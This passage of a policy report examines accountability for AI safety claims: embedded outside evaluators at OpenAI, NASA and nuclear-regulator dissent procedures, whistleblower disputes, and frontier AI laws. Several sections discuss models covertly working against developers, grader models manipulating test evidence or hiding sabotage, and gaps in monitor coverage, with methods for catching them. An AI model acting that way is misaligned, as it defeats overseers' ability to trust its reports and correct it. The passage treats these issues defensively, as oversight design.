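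Those terms could still produce useful reviews. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it tested how dangerous they could become if someone trained them further for harmful work. Outside experts spent several weeks examining its methods and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of the changes and published its reasons for rejecting the others. Anthropic could do the same with the comments on its Risk Reports.

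After the Hugging Face breach, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argued that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of their tasks from the announcement:

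- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.
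- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's task is closer to producing evidence than reviewing it, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. That work is respectable, but OpenAI shouldn't count it as an independent review of a claim.

Apollo Research's assignment fits a safety case best because it consists of four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The last is a version of the claim that a monitor's signal is still informative. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this design, in which outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's claims. It would work better if each claim had an owner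 at OpenAI who had to respond to the findings about it.

### What the assessors may see and publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also see selected alignment tests and safety case documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce wrote that this arrangement was not comparable to "employee-like" access.

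Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI approves individual staff members and can screen them for conflicts of interest. It needs some power like this for security, but it could also use it to keep out a known critic, so it would help if Transluce disclosed any rejections. OpenAI's general protocols for the programme also provide for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

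Staff interviews are more restricted. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's account is most valuable when it contradicts the company's. For this reason, Boeing's authorised employees got a direct channel of communication with the FAA in 2020.

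Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

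OpenAI may ask Transluce and Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but both organisations can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can't ask Apollo Research to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. These terms are better than METR's in June. However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face breach involved such a model, so the public could learn least about the models that prompted the programme.

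OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is normal for security flaws, which criminals could exploit. But when a finding shows that a safety claim was false, the report should include the original finding and its date, even if OpenAI has since fixed the problem. Otherwise, nobody outside the company could tell that it had released a model relying on a false claim.

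Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if that process doesn't resolve them. This direct access is the best part of the arrangement, because the committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings and the Board can reverse a release decision.

The committee's independence from the company is less clear. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, says that nine of the 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, also sit on the company's board. One of the two who don't appears to be Zico Kolter, whom OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named as the committee's chair. If Kolter still holds that post, disputes end with someone who has no duty to the company's investors, though other committee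 members may have one.

The first reports from inside the pilot are discouraging. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader plan, in which six people would spend four months on training, tests and internal use. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent a definite result. The pilot has months to run, and OpenAI may widen access. If it doesn't, a favourable report would support a claim about part of one model's training but provide very little evidence about the company's other models.

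### When an AI model produced the evidence

Reviewers increasingly have to check evidence that no person has read in full. One safety test can produce 100,000 transcripts of a model at work, and companies use other models to grade them and summarise the results. Anthropic warns in its policy that models used widely inside AI companies could have an opportunity to manipulate such evidence.

Two copies of the same model aren't independent reviewers, because they share their training and so may share a blind spot or, at worst, a hidden aim. If a Claude model writes a risk analysis and another copy approves it, the review doesn't reach even I1. A model from a different developer is somewhat better, although many models learn from similar data and may have similar weaknesses. Transluce can use some of its own tools on OpenAI's models, which also helps because the tools come from a different organization.

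AI companies could adapt a rule about software tools from ISO 26262. Before engineers rely on a tool, they have to consider whether a fault in it could introduce an error or hide one, and how likely they are to notice. The less likely they are to notice, the more evidence they need that the tool works. An AI grader would do badly on both questions, because it can hide an error by marking a bad transcript as good, and nobody will notice unless a person reads that transcript.

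Reading a random sample helps with honest mistakes. If a reviewer reads 300 of the 100,000 transcripts and finds all of them correctly graded, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. That still allows for nearly 1,000 errors, which may be acceptable if the errors are small and scattered. But if a model attempted sabotage in only ten transcripts and the grader passed them all, the chance that the reviewer's sample includes any of the ten is about 3%. For deliberate behaviour, the reviewer should concentrate on the transcripts where sabotage would have been most worthwhile, such as those where the model could edit logs or reach its own weights. Someone should also plant known examples of sabotage to find out how many the grader catches.

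The reviewer must sign only for the checking that was done. For example, a reviewer could sign that a named model, unrelated to the model under test, graded the transcripts and caught 46 of 50 planted examples of sabotage, and that people read a stated number of transcripts chosen in a stated way. No human reviewer could honestly sign that the transcripts contain no sabotage. The claim owner then has to argue that these checks are enough to support the claim, and should be able to do so without asking the model for help.

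## What happens when someone inside disagrees?

An employee of Anthropic or OpenAI who thinks a safety claim is wrong has several ways to say so. But neither company's published rules require anyone to answer the objection in writing, or to delay a release until someone has. NASA and the US nuclear regulator have procedures that require at least part of this. NASA wrote its procedure after losing two space shuttles, even though engineers had raised doubts about both in time to act.

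OpenAI may have received a warning of this kind months before the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to the company on 29 October. According to the letter, two employees told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the launches on schedule. The lawmakers took this from *The New York Times*, so the account is third-hand. They also wrote that OpenAI left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter.

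If the account is accurate, two people correctly disputed the claim that the monitor covered everything it needed to. A rule requiring a written answer might not have changed the executives' minds, but one of them would have had the difficult task of explaining why the models were safe to test without proper monitoring.

### Three kinds of objection

Suppose a tester believes that the company's biology test is much easier than real laboratory work. The tester could do any of these things:

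- Dissent: argue that the claim "this model cannot help a novice make a weapon" is wrong or poorly supported. Nobody need have broken a rule.
- Report a breach: tell the company that someone violated its policy, for example by skipping a test it had promised to run.
- Disclose: tell someone outside the company, such as a regulator, a safety organisation or a journalist.

A tester who dissents needs a quick judgement from someone who understands the subject. They will usually have to dissent openly, because colleagues can't discuss the test without knowing what the tester found. A tester who reports a breach needs an investigator who is independent of the person accused, and may want to stay anonymous. A tester who wants to disclose something needs to know beforehand what they may tell to whom, and needs legal protection in case the company wants them to stay silent.

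If a company offers only a misconduct channel, a tester has to accuse a colleague of wrongdoing to raise a technical doubt, and many people would rather drop the doubt. The opposite mistake is to treat a report of misconduct as a difference of opinion and send it to the manager it concerns. When neither internal route works, talking to outsiders becomes more attractive, even to people who would have preferred to settle the matter inside the company.

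### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would not seal properly in the cold. They recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest at which a shuttle had flown.

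NASA managers on the conference call challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. During the break, a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to think like a manager. The company's managers then excluded the engineers from the decision and reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody did so aloud. Challenger launched at about 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

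The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior NASA officials who approved the launch didn't know about Thiokol's original recommendation. The objection had reached a manager below them and gone no further. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that he and his colleagues had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

Seventeen years later, a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. NASA engineers asked through several informal channels for photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. The chair of the mission management team looked for someone with a formal requirement for the pictures, found nobody, and ended the effort. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but didn't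 send it to the managers. On 1 February 2003, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven crew members died.

The board that investigated this accident again found that engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe. It recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs.

A safety case is supposed to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, but on both occasions managers shifted it to the people with doubts. An AI company could easily do the same. If no one will delay a launch until a tester shows that the model can help make a weapon, the company is no longer relying on a claim that the model can't help make one.

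### NASA's formal dissent and technical authority

NASA's rules for space flight programmes now give a team member three choices when a decision goes against them. They can agree, disagree but support the decision, or disagree and file a formal dissent. A dissent must rest on sound reasons and concern something important enough for higher managers to review. It then follows these steps:

1. The two sides write a joint document. It sets out the facts they agree on, their different positions with reasons, the likely consequences, and what each side recommends.
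2. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In an urgent case, they can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards.
3. The manager decides and documents the decision. The dissenter receives a copy, and the decision becomes part of the project's record.
4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome or the process can appeal upwards, as far as the head of NASA.

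Writing the joint document often narrows a dispute, because the two sides record the facts they agree on. It also puts both positions on one page, so a manager can't easily mistake a dissent for a complaint. Because the level above is notified too, one manager can no longer stop an objection from reaching more senior people, as happened before Challenger's launch.

NASA's technical authorities for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health are separate from the line of authority that runs a programme. Their specialists don't depend on the programme manager for funding, and they must approve exceptions to the technical requirements they oversee. When a risk to human life remains, the relevant technical authority must agree on the technical merits, and the safety organisation must agree that the risk is acceptable. The people who will take the risk, or someone who represents them,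 must consent, and the programme manager must formally accept it. In safety case terms, NASA separates the reviewer from whoever accepts the risk.

NASA tries to resolve a dispute between the technical authority and the programme manager before acting. The technical authority has no absolute veto, though, and the manager can proceed at risk while the dispute goes up both chains of command. The manager must inform the next level of the technical authority of the decision to proceed.

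NASA's leaders tested the system in June 2006, when they reviewed the shuttle Discovery's next flight. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended that NASA redesign some of the foam on the fuel tank before launching. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections in the flight's official paperwork but didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

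The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since a flight with a one-in-a-hundred risk usually returns safely. But everyone with authority over the launch knew about the objection, and Griffin took personal responsibility for overruling it. This is a realistic standard for an AI company, whose chief executive will sometimes overrule objections, including sound ones.

### Two procedures at the US nuclear regulator

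The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, distinguishes between objections to a draft decision and objections to one it has already made.

The NRC has a non-concurrence process for drafts. Staff normally have to sign their agreement to documents they worked on, such as an inspection report or a licence approval. An employee who won't sign explains why on a form. Their supervisor adds comments, and the managers responsible for the document write a response, which may include changes to the draft. The form then goes with the document to the official who will sign it. That official should consider the objection before signing, so the process can delay a decision until the managers have responded.

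For settled positions, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. The employee describes the agency's position, their own view, and what could happen if the agency is wrong. Managers then appoint a panel, usually of three people who weren't involved in the original decision, including one the employee proposed. The panel writes a report, and a senior official decides in writing. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some cases, to the Commission itself. The original decision usually stays in force in the meantime.

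Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both procedures between 2012 and 2014. He thought the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment could survive an earthquake on newly discovered faults. The NRC rejected his opinion and his appeal, and the plant kept running. But a panel had examined his argument, senior officials had answered it in writing, and the agency published the file, so anyone who agrees with Peck can read why the NRC didn't.

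NRC staff use the process for differing professional opinions only a few times in a typical year. That could mean that people resolve most disagreements earlier, or that they are afraid to file. There is some evidence of fear in a 2018 internal NRC study of reprisals, which found that some employees hesitated to express differing views because they worried about their careers. Even a well-designed procedure at an agency devoted to safety doesn't remove the suspicion that a manager will remember a dissent when deciding promotions. An AI company should therefore check dissenters' pay and ratings for a year or two after they dissent. Boeing's experience with its authorised employees also supports this.

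### Barclays and the anonymous letters

A further weakness of misconduct reports is that the person they concern may be powerful enough to go looking for the author. In 2016, the British bank Barclays received anonymous letters about a recently hired senior employee, which also criticised how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had handled the matter. Staley asked the bank's security staff to find out who wrote one of the letters. They tried, with some help from an American law enforcement agency, but failed.

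In May 2018, two British regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, because he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance from the investigation. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job. Trying to identify whoever wrote the letters was enough for the fine, whether or not the letters were accurate, because it would show other employees that their anonymity depended on the chief executive's restraint.

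A reporting channel has to hide the reporter's identity from anyone the report criticises and from anyone who works for them. This is difficult at an AI company when the report criticises the chief executive, because the people who run the channel usually work for the chief executive.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

Anthropic staff can report violations of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name, or ask about a possible problem through an informal inquiry. Anthropic promises them a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the Officer. If the report concerns the Officer's conduct, at least one recipient will be a Board member.

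Anthropic also promises to investigate reports promptly, document its findings and protect those who report concerns from retaliation. The Board gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic notifies the Board promptly and may tell the public. It has also promised that no contractual ban on criticising the company will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

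The quarterly updates are valuable because they include the reports that management has dismissed. The Board can notice, for example, that three people have complained about the same monitor and that the company found nothing wrong each time. But the policy guarantees a Board recipient only for reports about the Officer, not for reports about the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports jointly with the Officer. An employee who thinks the chief executive pushed through a weak report might have to tell someone who works for the chief executive. Anthropic could extend the guarantee to reports about the chief executive by adding a few words to one sentence of the policy.

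In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy, which it says protects employees' right to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policies. The kinds of misconduct that staff can report include violations of law and "intentional violations" of OpenAI's policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. OpenAI also welcomes other kinds of reports and encourages people who aren't sure to report anyway.

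The word "intentional" makes this a poor fit for dissent. A colleague who sincerely believes a test is realistic hasn't intentionally violated anything, even if the test is far too easy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) described a wider category in its review of OpenAI's revisions. Examples include unsafe model outputs and gaps in red-teaming as well as violations of the *Preparedness Framework*, and AIWI reported that subject experts and senior leaders review these concerns separately. A dissenter might raise a gap in red-teaming, so this could be the closest OpenAI comes to a route for technical objections. AIWI also welcomed a bigger role for the compliance team, because it had worried about conflicts of interest in the legal team.

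OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on a model and the test results behind it, which helps anyone who might want to dispute the conclusion. But asking for a summary doesn't put an objection in front of the people who decide. Access to highly sensitive information is also limited, which could affect the biology and cybersecurity claims most.

| Procedure | Does anyone record the dissent? | Does anyone have to answer in writing? | Can it delay the decision? |
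|---|---|---|---|
| NASA formal dissent | Yes, in a document both sides write | Yes | Usually, but a manager can proceed at risk |
| NRC non-concurrence | Yes, on a form attached to the draft | Yes | Yes, until managers have answered |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Yes | Yes, after a panel has reported | Not normally, because the decision already stands |
| Anthropic staff comments on a Risk Report | Yes, the comments go to the approvers, the Board and the Trust | Not required | Not stated |
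| OpenAI Raising Concerns Policy and Safety Advisory Group | The group's reasoning, with no stated place for an individual's dissent | Not stated for technical objections | Not stated, and Leadership can decide without the group |

Anthropic comes closer to recording dissent, since a tester could use the staff comments to dispute a single numbered claim. But a tester who objects to the analysis of a model released between two Risk Reports may not be able to do this until after the launch.

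Both companies could adopt something like the NRC's non-concurrence form in a week. Anyone who helped produce the evidence for a claim could decline to endorse the claim and explain why in a page or less. The claim owner would have a few working days to reply, and the approver would see both the objection and the reply before deciding. Each company would also have to decide what happens when the approver doesn't have time to read them. If an error in the claim could kill many people, the release should wait.

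Employees who oppose AI development altogether could file repeated dissents to hold up every launch. A short deadline for the reply limits the delay. A company could also require each dissent to identify a specific claim and explain what evidence would settle it, which is hard to do insincerely more than a few times. The greater danger is probably that too few people will use the form.

A release can stop for safety reasons without anyone dissenting. Around the start of October, OpenAI shelved the launch of its next Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A failed test is easier to act on than a colleague's doubt about a test the model passed, because nobody has to be persuaded that the test was wrong.

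### Two resignations in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Coxon warned of human extinction and thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the Hugging Face breach contributed to Coxon's decision to leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged the risk from current models to be low. Hubinger and Coxon may therefore have disagreed less about future danger than about whether it is responsible to keep building AI.

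David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he had worked there for three and a half years and had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. OpenAI makes its safety claims in these reports.

Robinson described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working. But he wrote that as the company rushed from launch to launch, it was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that he wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He didn't think new regulations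 would be enough, because he saw culture as the main problem.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

The nuclear comparison is strongest on procedure. A plant operator has to show that a change is safe before making it, and an ordinary worker can take a concern straight to a regulator with the power to shut the plant down. The comparison is weaker on engineering, because reactor designers understand how reactors fail far better than anyone understands how advanced AI models fail. Robinson seems to accept this, since he also called for a new science of controlling autonomous AI systems.

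A procedure for dissenting on single claims wouldn't have resolved the disagreement behind either resignation, because Coxon objected to the whole enterprise and Robinson to its pace and culture. But a company's culture is visible in particular decisions, such as cutting a test short or leaving a doubt out of a system card. If OpenAI had kept a record of dissents over 12 launches, its Board could have checked Robinson's criticism against that record instead of having only his word and the company's to go on.

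### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety and alignment staff. All three had done work closely related to safety cases. Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face breach, Balesni had worked on alignment tests and on monitoring models' reasoning, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's safety case programme.

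OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on confidential information. A spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed this (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, Sinkewicz (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that they allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI later told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

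The researchers dispute this. They gave their account in an open letter to the Board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they didn't believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required:

- Korbak said that the company was still writing its rules for the breach investigation while he was working on it, and that he had made every effort to follow them. He told the public that OpenAI had given its reason only verbally, without details of what he had said to METR.
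- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he had checked in with his managers, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang said that she lost her job over access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

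They also denied leaking information for a press article about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had hurt their efforts to limit such designs.

The House Democrats' letter adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Redwood had examined the breach alongside METR. Someone hiding a leak might use disappearing messages, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. They make it harder for either side to prove what the chats contained.

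Nobody outside the company can yet tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't published what the three allegedly shared, and it may have good reason not to, since publishing it could reveal the same secrets. OpenAI's explanation could also be accurate for one of the three and not for the others. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the company's reason as a "breach of trust", a broad phrase that could apply to all three without specifying what each allegedly did.

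The way OpenAI handled the dismissals is easier to judge. If Korbak's account is accurate, the company dismissed the person who had worked most closely with its outside investigators and gave no written reason. Even if he had broken a rule, his former colleagues couldn't tell from his dismissal which one. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people still at OpenAI were now afraid to work in ways that had been normal a month earlier, and asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

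They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. It didn't, and in November it invited in METR and three other organisations as embedded assessors. The programme's rules partly meet the request for clarity. Employees can tell from them when they may talk to an assessor, but mostly because the rules restrict these conversations and often forbid them.

The lawmakers asked Sam Altman to promise that OpenAI wouldn't fire people for sharing safety information. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or for talking to safety groups, and wanted answers by 13 November.

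### Whom California's law protects

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected whistleblowing by employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't forbid or punish a disclosure if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

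The protection applies only when the employee tells the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a covered job who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the reporter on the investigation every month and inform officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. This exclusion goes further than Anthropic's policy because it applies even to a chief executive.

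An employee who sues must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A company that gave its reasons only verbally could struggle to meet this demanding standard.

The law leaves out many people who might notice a problem. It may not cover a product engineer who discovers that a monitor is switched off, and it doesn't cover contractors, because they aren't employees. California's general whistleblower law protects most employees, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Releasing a model on the basis of an unrealistic biology test may not violate any law. The European Union's whistleblower directive is broader in one way, because it protects contractors as well as staff. In some circumstances it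 also protects people who go public.

Most professional dissent also falls outside SB 53. A tester may think a claim is 80% likely to be true when the company has written that it is certain. That tester will rarely have evidence of a specific and substantial danger, and the law gives them no right to an answer.

METR and Redwood Research are not on SB 53's list of protected recipients either. The three researchers probably had covered jobs, and the law would have protected a qualifying warning they sent to the Attorney General. It would not have protected the same warning sent to Greenblatt, who would have been much better able to judge whether it was correct. Until the law changes, employees who work with outside experts depend on their company's permission, so they should get it in writing, including which organisations they may talk to and which subjects they may discuss.

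## What does the law require, and does personal accountability change behaviour?

The European Union, California and New York all have rules on how frontier AI companies manage severe risks. None of them requires a company to name the person responsible for a safety claim, or makes that person liable if the claim is false. Financial rules are stricter. British banks must tell their regulators which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business, and American chief executives must personally certify their companies' financial reports. Managers seem to take more care under these rules, but there is much less evidence that their companies have fewer failures.

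### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, large-scale risks specific to these models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

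Each signatory must have a framework that describes how it allocates responsibility for assessing and reducing systemic risk. It must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The full text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility into four parts. Companies may adapt the division to their own structure, but the Code presumes that a large company has complied if it follows this pattern:

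| Responsibility | Who holds it | Nearest role in a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | None, because the committee watches the process and not a claim |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, with narrower duties for the managers below them | Claim owner, but for a whole risk |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products | Partly evidence producer and partly reviewer |
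| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Reviewer |

Under this pattern, the people who create a risk own it, and an executive with no product to launch monitors them. If OpenAI has put research and safety under one executive, as Chen reported in July, that person could own the risks but couldn't also fill the monitoring role. OpenAI could give that role to somebody else, or argue that a different arrangement suits its structure.

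A company must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. Because the board has to oversee whether those resources match the risk, this requirement could help a tester who has only a few days to examine a model.

However, a company could follow this pattern without assigning a single claim. It might write that its head of research owns biological risk without saying who answers for the claim that the biology tests are realistic. The Code lets duties "cascade" down to operational managers, which could reach individual claims, but only where the organisation is complex enough to need it. The job titles it mentions are only examples. It also has no separate role for accepting the remaining risk, so the executives who own the risk could also be the approver and the risk acceptor.

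The Commission's power to demand information, gain access to models or order recalls was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company pays them regardless of who made the mistake.

### State laws in America

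California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. One of the ten subjects the framework must address is "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure the company carries out the other nine. The law is no more specific than this about who should do what. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measured the law against ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment.

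SB 53 also gives companies a reason to be vague, because they have to comply with whatever they publish. If OpenAI wrote in its framework that the Chief Information Security Officer must approve every copy of the weights, it could break the law by making a single unapproved copy. If it wrote only that it has "appropriate controls", a breach would be much harder to prove. A law that required every company to name its claim owners would remove this penalty for being specific.

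SB 53's ban on false statements does more to hold developers responsible for their claims. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer that made an honest mistake has a defence if it had reasonable grounds for what it wrote.

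Suppose a company reports that it monitors all internal use of a model, while one of its engineers knows of three unmonitored experiments. The statement is false, but it may still have been reasonable, depending on what the company did to check. A claim owner's records could show that the company asked every research team and that one of them gave a wrong answer. They could also show that the owner knew about the experiments and said nothing. Without an owner, both the company and the state would find it harder to prove their case.

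Only California's Attorney General can enforce these rules, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to large developers (defined in the law as those with annual revenue above $500 million), so it doesn't apply to the executive who approved a false statement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*). The act repeats California's wording on internal governance and false statements. Private citizens can't sue under it.

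The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement that names a main contact and two substitutes. These contacts must receive government inquiries, but they need not know whether any safety claim is true. Registration is already open, and the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act on 17 November (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

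New York could go further without a new law, because the disclosure statement must contain all the information that the new AI office asks for. The office could ask AI companies who is responsible for the security of their model weights. It belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which already requires a bank's highest-ranking executive and its security chief to sign a yearly statement on whether the bank complied with the department's cybersecurity rules.

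Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks, and the lead auditor must sign the report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. So the law requires a personal signature from the auditor, but not from the people at the company who made the claims. Penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations, and only the Attorney General can seek them (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)).

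Executives at AI companies may face more personal liability under securities law than under any of these acts. Anthropic announced in an S-1 filing that it had met its automated-research threshold. The chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the directors have to sign such a filing. Once it takes effect, investors who lose money because of a material error can sue the signers and all the directors personally. Those sued can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably. But the law protects people who buy the shares, and doesn't cover someone harmed by a model whose developer never sold shares.

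### Senior managers in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to show which executives were responsible for their banks' failures. HBOS was one of the largest banks to collapse, yet the regulator fined only one of its executives, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

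Parliament's answer was the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. It has three main parts:

- **Statement of responsibilities.** Each senior manager has a document that sets out what they are responsible for. Regulators normally have to approve the manager before they start the job.
- **Responsibilities map.** Banks and other large firms must keep one document that shows how all these responsibilities fit together, who reports to whom, and that there are no gaps.
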